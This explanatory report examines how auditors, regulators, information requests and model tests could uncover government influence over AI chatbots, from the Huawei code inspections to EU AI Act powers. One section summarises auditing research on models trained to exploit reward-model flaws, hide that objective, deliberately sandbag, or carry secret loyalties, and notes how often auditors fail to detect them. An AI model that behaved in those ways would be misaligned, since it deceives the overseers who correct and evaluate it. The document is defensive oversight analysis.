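Many business customers have the right to audit their AI supplier, but they rarely learn much by using it. A hospital that sends patient notes to a chatbot company remains responsible for them under EU data protection law, which requires the contract to allow audits and inspections. Large suppliers seldom let each customer into their offices and usually hand over an accounting firm's report on security controls instead, such as limits on who can open stored conversations. The supplier largely chooses which controls the firm tests, and these are unlikely to include how the supplier handles secret government demands.

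Customers can learn more from a clause that requires notice. The standard terms that European firms use to send personal data abroad require the foreign supplier to tell the customer about any binding government demand for that data. If the law forbids this, the supplier must try to get the ban waived. The supplier must also warn the customer if it can no longer keep to the terms, and the customer must then stop sending data. The customer could guess the reason for such a warning, but the clause covers only the data the customer sent, so the customer would not be told about a change to the model.

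Three other kinds of inspector can see more:

| Inspector | What it can see | What it can tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| Business customer | Security reports, and sometimes records about its own data | Usually nothing, because the contract is confidential |
| Private assessor | Policies, staff and files that the company agrees to open | A verdict, often with few details |
| Cleared government overseer | Classified records within its legal remit | The unclassified parts of its reports |
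| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Its decisions, without business secrets or classified facts |

### Inspecting code at Huawei, Microsoft and Kaspersky

Britain spent years examining the products of Huawei, a Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment, because it feared the Chinese government's influence. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where engineers with British security clearances could read its source code. Huawei paid for the centre, but the centre's staff were independent of the company, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. A parliamentary committee complained in 2013 that this looked like self-policing, so the government created a board to supervise the centre. Ernst & Young, an accounting firm, audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, according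 to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*.

The supervisors published a verdict every year. For 2015–16, they were satisfied that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated" (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report*, 2016). Two years later, they could provide "only limited assurance" (HCSEC Oversight Board, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*). In 2019, after the engineers had evaluated more than three dozen products, the supervisors repeated that verdict. They said they did not believe Chinese state interference had caused the defects (Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei*, 2019). They blamed "basic engineering competence and cybersecurity hygiene" (quoted by the South China Morning Post). The following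 year's report described flaws of "national significance" (ITPro, *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*).

The inspectors found many security flaws but no instruction from Beijing. They might not have recognised a flaw planted on Beijing's orders, because a deliberate backdoor can look identical to a careless mistake in code. They also could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks, since Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same program from the same source code. In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main reason was that new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chips, and the government no longer thought the centre could vouch for the redesigned equipment.

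Microsoft has shown source code to governments since 2003 and later opened inspection rooms in several countries. Officials can study products such as Windows there under confidentiality agreements, but they can't take copies away. The agencies don't generally publish what they find, so the rooms may reassure a government that buys Windows, but the public learns almost nothing from them.

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, opened its first inspection centre in Zurich in 2018, a year after the US government told federal agencies to remove its software. Visitors can read the source code and the rules for detecting viruses. They can also build the program themselves and compare it with the version on sale, which addresses the problem the engineers in Banbury could not solve. The US Commerce Department still banned sales of Kaspersky software in 2024. It feared that the Russian government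 could order the company to misuse its access to customers' computers in future, and no inspection of today's code can rule that out. Inspecting a chatbot that its developer updates every month has the same limit.

### What secrecy law kept from private assessors

Auditors are more likely to find a government's instructions in a company's files than in its code. Companies in the Global Network Initiative agree to let an outside assessor examine their files every few years. The assessor reads the company's policies, interviews staff and reviews a sample of past government demands to see how the company handled them. The initiative's board then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to protect free expression and privacy.

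Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the first companies to complete the process, and in January 2014 the board published its finding that all three were compliant. Later rounds, covering five companies in 2016 and eleven in 2020, were also favourable.

The 2014 verdict came out seven months after Edward Snowden's leaks, when many readers wanted to know how the same companies had dealt with the NSA. The assessors could not tell them, because American law prevented the companies from showing outsiders their national-security demands. This gap was acknowledged in the published findings. EFF had already resigned its membership in October 2013, saying it could not take part while companies were unable to tell it about compromises they might have been forced to make.

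EFF's objection is hard to answer. An assessor who has seen only ordinary police requests can honestly report that a company handles them well, but readers may take this as approval of everything the company does for governments. The assessments are still useful for demands without a gag, including most of the known demands about AI models.

The main obstacle for these is that there may be no written record. The Global Network Initiative recommends that companies keep records of government interventions in their AI services, decide in advance what to do when officials will not put a demand in writing, and include AI services in its assessments "where relevant". If a developer followed this advice, the employee who took the call about the hospital-hacking model would have to make a note of it. An assessor could read that note two years later, and normally no secrecy statute would prevent this.

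### An overseer with one member

Some overseers can see classified information, including members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records lacked a proper legal basis. It had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. However, the board began its review only after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence.

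The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. It has had one member since early 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democrats, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a judge declared their dismissals void in May 2025 (Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025)). The D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025).

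The appeals judges then put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered a similar dismissal (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. That ruling makes it much harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win, though in November James was still urging judges to side with them (2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*).

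The board's staff continue to publish under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In their April 2026 report on Section 702, they largely praised the surveillance programme and warned that the FBI might be searching for Americans' information too rarely. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "a BethCLOB report", after the remaining member, Beth Williams. She also published an article urging Congress to renew the law. But PCLOB's *Events and Press* lists a later report in which the staff found that the FBI's process for ranking domestic terrorism threats "lacks rigor and clarity".

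Even at full strength, the board could review only some demands on AI developers. It oversees government agencies and has no general right to inspect a company. If the FBI searched chatbot prompts for a suspected terrorist, the board could examine what the FBI did. A search for whoever leaked a defence document might fall outside the board's counterterrorism remit, and an instruction about a referendum almost certainly would.

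### The European Commission's inspection powers

The European Commission can inspect the developer directly. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. Article 53, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a developer to keep documentation of how it trained and tested a model, and to give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, on request. Under an annex, the documentation must cover where the training data came from, how the developer selected it and why it made key design choices. Developers that publish their models under a free and open-source licence are largely exempt, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk".

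Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. A company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

If documents are not enough, the text in RGPD's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself to check whether a developer is complying with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk to the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets inspectors demand the weights, the source code, the servers that run the model and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. They can also have the developer switch off any logging that would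 record what they did.

These powers go well beyond those the Huawei engineers or the private assessors had. The regulation's list does not name training data, which auditors have found very useful in experiments. The AI Office could probably still get it through employee-level access or by requesting it as information.

The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months, and the experts must keep what they see confidential. The Commission may need their help because its own evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain to have at least 160 people supervising these models by 2030.

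### Which government demands the Commission could find

The AI Act does not require developers to report government demands. The AI Office would have to come across one while checking something else.

It has the best chance with a training demand. A developer that had fine-tuned its chatbot to call the disputed referendum lawful would have to describe the new examples in its documentation, or leave them out and risk a fine. The EU's code of practice for the most advanced models also lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk that developers must assess, which might give the AI Office a second reason to investigate. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A developer could therefore still face a penalty if the ministry's letter surfaced long after the vote.

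The result might depend on which government wrote the letter. The AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company operates them. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* criticises this wording because the EU's top court had distinguished between what states do themselves and what they make private firms do. A chatbot that anybody can use is not exclusively a security tool, so it should remain covered. But a member state could argue that its instruction was a matter of national security, which the EU treaties leave to national governments. A non-EU government could not argue this, because the same court held in 2020 that the treaty clause protects only member states.

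A demand for access to stored conversations falls mostly outside the AI Act, because searching them does not change the model. Data protection authorities would be the natural inspectors. Verfassungsblog points out that EU data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, although that law has its own national-security exclusion.

The Act is also a poor tool for finding a deployment demand. Under the 2024 text reproduced by ETO AGORA, it does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market, and a model that an official has persuaded a developer to hold back has not reached the market. The Commission might know the model exists, because developers must notify it when they expect to produce one of the most powerful models, but it would have no obvious right to ask why the launch was late.

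In urgent cases, the Commission itself can also order a developer to keep a model off the EU market without first opening formal proceedings. The regulation does not require the developer to keep the order secret, so the developer could announce it.

It is less certain what the Commission could tell the public about another government's demand. The AI Act's confidentiality article, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires officials to protect national-security interests and information that a member state has classified. But the Commission can publish information that a company considers confidential if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure, after giving the company a week to object. The Commission could therefore overrule a developer that had labelled the ministry's letter a business secret, but it would be in a much weaker position if the ministry had classified the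 letter.

### Records that would show altered training

An auditor who wanted to know whether somebody had tampered with a model would start with four kinds of records:

- a list of every data file used in each training run, with a digital fingerprint of each file
- past versions of the written guidance that tells the model, or the people who grade its answers, what a good answer is
- past versions of the standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation
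- the approvals for each change, including who asked for it and why

The fingerprint, or "hash", is a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, so nobody can replace the file without being detected after the company has recorded its hash.

In the referendum example, the auditor would compare the list for this month's model with last month's and find one new file of several hundred answers about the vote. The auditor would then look for a record of its approval. A request from the election-information team would have a project history and probably some user complaints behind it, but if the file came from the legal department with no explanation, the auditor should interview someone about it.

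Staff can also bypass the approvals. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation, avoiding the normal review, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing the instructions. There was no sign of government involvement, but one person had been able to do roughly what the ministry wants.

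A hash can show that nobody has altered a recorded file, but not that the list of files is complete. The auditor can test for missing files by repeating the training. Repeating months of pre-training would be far too expensive, but fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is cheap. The auditor could take the weights saved before the update, train them on the listed files, and ask both the new copy and the public model about the referendum. If the copy mentions the observers who called the vote rigged and the public model does not, the company has probably left something out. Training runs differ slightly at random, so the two sets of weights will rarely match exactly, and the auditor would need to repeat the comparison a few times.

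### Public logs of software versions

Even complete records of one model are of limited use if customers are talking to another. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, addresses this problem. It handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and lets the phone check which software a server is running before sending it any data.

Apple calculates a hash of each software release and adds it to a public log. Anyone can check that Apple has never removed or changed an entry. When a server starts, a security chip measures the software the server has loaded and signs the result. The user's phone compares this signed measurement with the log, and encrypts the user's request so that only servers running a logged release can read it. Apple also publishes the software within 90 days, so that researchers can look for flaws and confirm that it matches the hash.

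This would make it difficult to carry out the surveillance demand described earlier, in which an intelligence agency wants one suspect to receive an altered chatbot. The suspect's phone would not use the altered version unless it was in the log, and if the developer added it, everybody could see an extra release. An AI developer that copied the design would have to log the model's weights and standing instructions too, since an agency could otherwise change those without changing the software.

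The log would be less useful against the referendum demand, because every customer would receive the same altered model and its hash would look like that of any other monthly update. But the entry would still show when the model changed. If the developer also had to preserve each logged version, researchers who became suspicious two years later could test the exact model that voters had used.

### Looking for a planted objective

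If the records are missing or false, the auditor has to find the change in the model itself. Researchers test whether this is possible by giving a model a secret aim and asking other people to discover it.

Anthropic's Samuel Marks and colleagues described the best-known experiment in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed weaknesses in the system that grades AI answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. They then trained it not to admit this. Four teams, who knew only that something was wrong with the model, had three days to investigate. The three teams that could examine the weights and search the training data all found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

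Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the teams' success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data. That is probably right, but the team that failed also had no access to the model's weights, and a single team is a small sample.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which work much faster than human auditors. An agent that could chat with the model, search its data and study its internal workings solved the puzzle in 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

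*AuditBench* (2026) broadened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a secret loyalty to a particular country. An AI investigator did best with tools for asking the model a wide variety of questions. Tools for studying the model's internals sometimes helped, but less than their results in isolation had suggested. Models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations were much harder to catch than models that had learned it from documents describing it. The ministry's several hundred sample answers are example conversations, so a model trained on them would belong to the harder group.

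In all these experiments there was something to find, but a real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, only some of which deliberately performed below their ability. A second team with access to the weights could not reliably identify the ones that did.

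| Experiment | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | Weights and training data | Three of three teams succeeded |
| Marks and colleagues, human team | Conversation only | The one team failed |
| Anthropic's AI agents | Conversation, data search and internal workings | 13% of single attempts; 42% with pooled findings |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Weights | No reliable way to separate guilty from innocent models |
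| *AuditBench* | Varied by test | Best results from tools that question the model; lower success when it had learned from example conversations |

An auditor who has both last month's and this month's weights can use a more promising method. Julian Minder and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), ran the same unrelated text through a model before and after fine-tuning it on a narrow subject. The difference in internal activity revealed the subject. This method might detect that a model had been fine-tuned only on answers about the referendum. But the researchers also found that mixing the new examples with ordinary text largely removed the trace, and a monthly update would routinely mix them with thousands of other examples.

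With present methods, an auditor should insist on seeing the training data. An auditor with only the weights may find a planted change, but failing to find one isn't good evidence that there was none. Outsiders with no access have to rely on comparing a chatbot's answers, which the next section covers.

### When the auditor is gagged too

An auditor with wide access to a developer's files might find a secret order among them. The gags on NSLs and British technical capability notices make no exception for auditors, so a developer cannot lawfully show an auditor either document without official permission. An auditor who saw one with permission would also have to keep it secret. The developer's lawyers will probably remove such files before the audit begins, and the auditor may never know that anything is missing.

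One remedy is to have auditors with security clearances report to a legislature, whose members could then question ministers, cut a budget or change the law. But the legislators may be unable to tell voters why. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how their government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act. He could not describe the interpretation, and the public learned of it two years later from Snowden. The executive also controls who sees classified evidence, as Twitter's lawyer discovered, and the dismissals at the privacy board show how quickly a president can disable an oversight body he dislikes. A committee in Washington would be unlikely to hear about a secret British or Indian order to the same company.

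An auditor could instead refuse to certify the developer. Financial auditors already do this when a client withholds important records, by stating that they cannot give an opinion on its accounts. The auditor can refuse without having seen the order, as long as it has noticed that the company would not open certain files. An auditor can also lower its verdict by degrees, as the Huawei supervisors did when they went from "sufficiently mitigated" to "only limited assurance".

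A gagged auditor could not explain a refusal the way the Huawei supervisors explained their findings, which they blamed on bad engineering rather than Chinese interference. Customers would have to guess whether the developer had received a secret order or just kept untidy records. Prosecutors could argue that a refusal issued soon after an order reveals the order, as they might with a lapsed warrant canary. In most such arrangements, the developer also chooses and pays its auditor, and could look for a more agreeable one the next year.

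Fixed wording, agreed with the government before any order arrives, would reduce the legal risk. An auditor might choose between three statements:

> 1. We examined every change to the model since the last audit and found none made at a government's request.
> 2. We examined every change that the law allowed us to see and found none made at a government's request.
> 3. We could not examine enough of the changes to reach a conclusion.

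The auditor would never have to lie, and officials who had approved the second statement could hardly prosecute somebody for using it. They might refuse to approve it for that reason, because readers would infer that an order had arrived if a developer moved from the first statement to the second. The government would probably insist that every auditor use the second statement every year, just as it insisted that the lowest reporting band start at zero. Readers would then get the same caveat that accompanied the 2014 assessments of Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, but no warning when an order arrived.

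Keeping the auditor away from legal papers may work better. The auditor would check only whether the recorded data, instructions and approvals account for the model that the public uses. In the referendum example, the auditor could publish that several hundred answers about the vote had entered the training data without a recorded reason. The auditor would have learned this by comparing files and testing the model, without being told about an order, so a gag that binds the developer and the people it informs would not obviously apply. Officials could respond by classifying the training files or by having the developer invent a reason, but a developer that invented a reason would be lying to its auditor, and perhaps to the AI Office too.

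This kind of audit would miss the search for people who asked about the leaked document, because the search leaves the model unchanged. But it could find some trace of the telephone call about the hospital-hacking model. The auditor could record when the model passed the developer's own release tests and when it went on sale, and ask what the engineers did in the two months between.

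## Finding state influence from outside the company

People who have no right to inspect a developer can still ask the government for its records or question the model without the developer's help. A records request could produce the ministry's letter about the referendum if officials kept a copy and no exemption covers it. Testing the chatbot could show that its answers about the vote are slanted, but not whether anyone wrote a letter.

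### Four questions to 16 agencies

In 2026 the Oversight Board sent freedom-of-information requests to six agencies in Brazil, four in India, four in the UK and one each in Germany and South Africa. Asare-Kyei explains that the Board used social media companies' reports of government demands to choose countries whose officials might also be approaching AI firms. It asked each agency whether it had contacted AI companies to do any of four things:

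- obtain users' prompts, or aggregate data about prompts
- obtain the answers that models gave to users
- have a model produce, or not produce, specific information
- have a model promote particular opinions or factual claims, or avoid them

The Board also asked for examples of any such requests and their legal basis. Its questions cover the access and training examples well, but none is about delaying a release.

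| Agency | Reply |
|---|---|
| All six Brazilian agencies | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| Germany's Federal Network Agency | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| Three Indian ministries | No such information, or no relevant policy |
| India's Election Commission | Refused, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property; refused again on appeal |
| UK Home Office and Ofcom, the communications regulator | No such information, or no relevant policy |
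| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Too expensive to answer; no reply to a narrower request |
| London's Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy; would neither confirm nor deny holding the rest |
| South Africa's communications department | No formal response |

Asare-Kyei describes all the requests as declined. That is slightly unfair to the 12 agencies that said they had nothing, since an agency that has never written to an AI company has no letter to release. But there is reason to doubt these replies were complete. In January 2026 India's technology ministry publicly ordered X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing obscene images, and Ofcom announced that it had urgently contacted X and xAI about the same problem. Both look like contacts about what a model may produce. The agencies may have decided that a letter to a social network fell outside the request, or they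 may have searched the wrong files.

The Election Commission's refusal is more suggestive, because an official normally needs to have information before deciding that it is a trade secret. But officials also cite exemptions without checking for records, so the refusal is only weak evidence of a demand, though it is a good reason to file a follow-up request.

Freedom-of-information laws generally give people a right to existing documents, but don't require agencies to write new explanations. An agency can therefore easily refuse a question such as "have you ever contacted an AI company?" or answer it with a quick "no". British departments can also refuse a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. A requester who suspected the ministry in the referendum example would do better to ask for all emails between the ministry's press office and one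 developer in March.

Even a well-written request will miss some demands. British and Indian law largely exclude the intelligence agencies, and American law excludes the president's closest advisers. If the official who phoned about the hospital-hacking model kept no notes, a requester could hope to find at most a calendar entry.

### An unclassified framework that the White House won't publish

The public cannot read the US government's written rules for reviewing AI models before release. The executive order of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a voluntary framework for sharing those models before release. Under the framework, developers would give the government early access to the models and help to choose "trusted partners" to receive them before everyone else. The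 order did not classify the framework. Under the order, nothing in the framework authorises compulsory licensing or approval of models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe it. The official told Axios that the lack of classification did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people who said only participating companies would get the details. Axios reported in September that those companies had seen a draft and sent back changes, but that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at a meeting in early August, so they were working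 largely from memory.

In that remark, the official refused to publish but gave no reason. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked why. Fortune (2026) could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or simply did not want comments from outside experts.

A columnist at Semafor made a better case for secrecy than the administration had. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the reviews are useful mainly because they give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument for hiding test results and methods, but it is less persuasive for hiding the names of the participating companies or the rules on who may use an unreleased model.

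Secrecy also creates a practical problem for the programme. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Officials had told AI firms that they would hold a public event to promote the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could still share models with other governments.

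### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It wrote to the Treasury, the export-control office (BIS) and the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the government's legal authority. It also asked for the terms, participants and legal authority for GOLD EAGLE, a programme launched in July in which companies and agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

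FOIA gives an agency 20 working days to answer a request, and ten calendar days to decide whether to handle it urgently. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days. BIS and the Treasury did not reply in time, and the science office asked the nonprofit to deliver its request another way.

Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that they lose their value within weeks because developers release new models so often and the government applies the hidden rules to each one. The nonprofit did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In a separate motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month.

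The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the government told the nonprofit that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal. With its letter the government enclosed a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal grounds for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the entries:

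| Record | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy, and the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as such a statute. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers the government's internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president.

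The government's claim to Exemption 1 is surprising because an official had called the document unclassified in August. The government may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part and reviews each document individually. Or the seven pages may contain parts of the classified thresholds. The government would then have to explain why it could not black out those parts and release the rest. In its letter, it argues that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that no portion can be separated.

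The other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The 2015 Act protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies give to the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. Exemption 5 is meant to let officials discuss drafts candidly, and courts have refused to let agencies use it to hide a final policy they are already applying. Officials had also shown the text to AI companies. The government could answer that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so isn't law. That is a respectable legal argument, but it is less convincing because BIS recently took two models off the market.

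The government has a stronger case for withholding the 28 messages, because it says it derived the names from confidential customer lists. It may also be able to withhold the draft order, since Exemption 5 is meant to protect drafts and legal advice. But the draft is the only record the government identified as covering its legal authority for the two programmes. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these exemptions as of 6 November.

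Although the government released nothing, the dates in the index are informative. The earliest message about trusted partners has the same date as Altman's memo telling OpenAI's staff that the government would approve customers one by one, which supports his account over the milder public announcement. The latest is from mid-September, more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale. Officials therefore continued to clear customers for unreleased models after the public disputes of June ended.

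### Designing a test of the model

Someone testing a chatbot for state influence starts with a fixed list of questions and changes one condition at a time. A single odd answer proves little, because models choose their words partly at random, so the tester asks each question several times. Each comparison points to a different part of the system:

| What the tester changes | What a difference may reveal | A common innocent explanation |
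|---|---|---|
| The country in the question | Special treatment of one government | Less information about that country in the training data |
| The developer | One company's training or policies | A general reluctance to discuss politics |
| The language | Slanted sources in that language | Weaker skills in that language |
| The user's location | A filter for one country | Compliance with a published local law |
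| The chatbot app or the programming interface | A filter outside the model's weights | An ordinary safety filter |
| The version of the model | A change between two dates | New training data or a general redesign |

The tester then scores the answers. A refusal is fairly easy to recognise, although a limerick that praises a minister when the tester asked for mockery should probably count as one too. Slant is harder to measure. For the referendum, a tester could list five undisputed facts, including that observers called the vote rigged, and count how many appear in each answer. This is more reliable than asking readers whether an answer "feels" biased, but it misses slant in an answer that mentions all five facts in a dismissive tone.

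### The Oversight Board's test of political speech

The Oversight Board published one of the larger tests in July 2026. In March it had put seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or depict it in satire. Each request named one of four leaders or institutions from one of ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

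The Board repeated everything five times and collected 13,524 responses. People labelled a sample, and the Board used those labels to build classifiers that labelled the rest. On a fresh sample of 390 responses, the classifiers agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

The models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the restrictive places and 14% about the permissive ones. The Board found no significant difference in refusals for opinions or violent material. The gap varied enormously between models:

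| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Refusals alone are not good evidence of a government order. By that measure, Anthropic, Meta and Google would look more suspect than DeepSeek, the only Chinese company in the study. The American companies' models had much more likely become cautious about countries where a flyer can put somebody in prison. Google's two models also behaved very differently from each other, which is hard to explain by a single instruction to the whole company.

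Taiwan's result is also hard to explain by law alone. Taiwan does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Some models may treat any topic involving Taiwan as sensitive because so much writing about it concerns the dispute with China.

The developers' models differed more clearly on the opinion questions. DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer favourable to China's authorities all 60 times, DeepSeek-R1 in 84% of 56 answers, and Grok 4 Fast in 2% of 60. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable to Turkey's government only 2% of the time, so it was not simply polite about every strict government.

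The study has limits as a way to find secret demands. The Board asked its questions only in English and from an Australian internet address. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, with their extra content filters switched off. If a government had persuaded a developer to add a filter to its own chatbot, or to change answers only for users in one country, this test would have missed it. The size of the overall gap is also uncertain because the study covered only ten places.

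### Tests of Chinese models

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, and repeated the exercise 100 times. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did respond, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

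Pan and Xu asked their questions in both Chinese and English to test whether training data could explain the difference. China has censored its internet for decades, so a model trained on Chinese text would absorb a one-sided view even if nobody intended it to. A model answering in English can draw on a much wider range of sources. The Chinese models still refused more often than the American ones in English, which suggests that their developers had intervened deliberately.

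In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests, most of them about ability and security. On questions about Chinese politics, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI ran copies of DeepSeek's published weights on its own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference.

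CAISI has more resources than most academic testers, but it is part of the US government, which is competing with China and had ordered it to look for this kind of slant. It did not run a matching test for official American narratives. Its finding about DeepSeek agrees with the independent studies and is probably right. But a Chinese agency testing American models would choose different questions, and it would help readers to see both sets.

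Political training can also affect answers that have nothing to do with politics. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. When the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27%. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. CrowdStrike thought the worse code was an accident, and that training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line might have taught it to associate certain words with something bad. It did not conclude that anyone had told DeepSeek to make the code insecure.

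### Four causes of the same answer

A slanted answer may look the same whether it comes from a secret order, a published law, the company's own caution or the training data.

Published law explains much of what testers find in Chinese models. Under guidance issued in 2024, developers must keep a list of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. They must also keep a list of questions that the model should answer, so that it doesn't avoid politics altogether. A developer following this guidance would produce a model with high refusal rates even if no official had ever contacted it privately. To find evidence of a secret demand, testers would have to find behaviour that the public rules don't explain, such as a model suddenly refusing to discuss one minor official.

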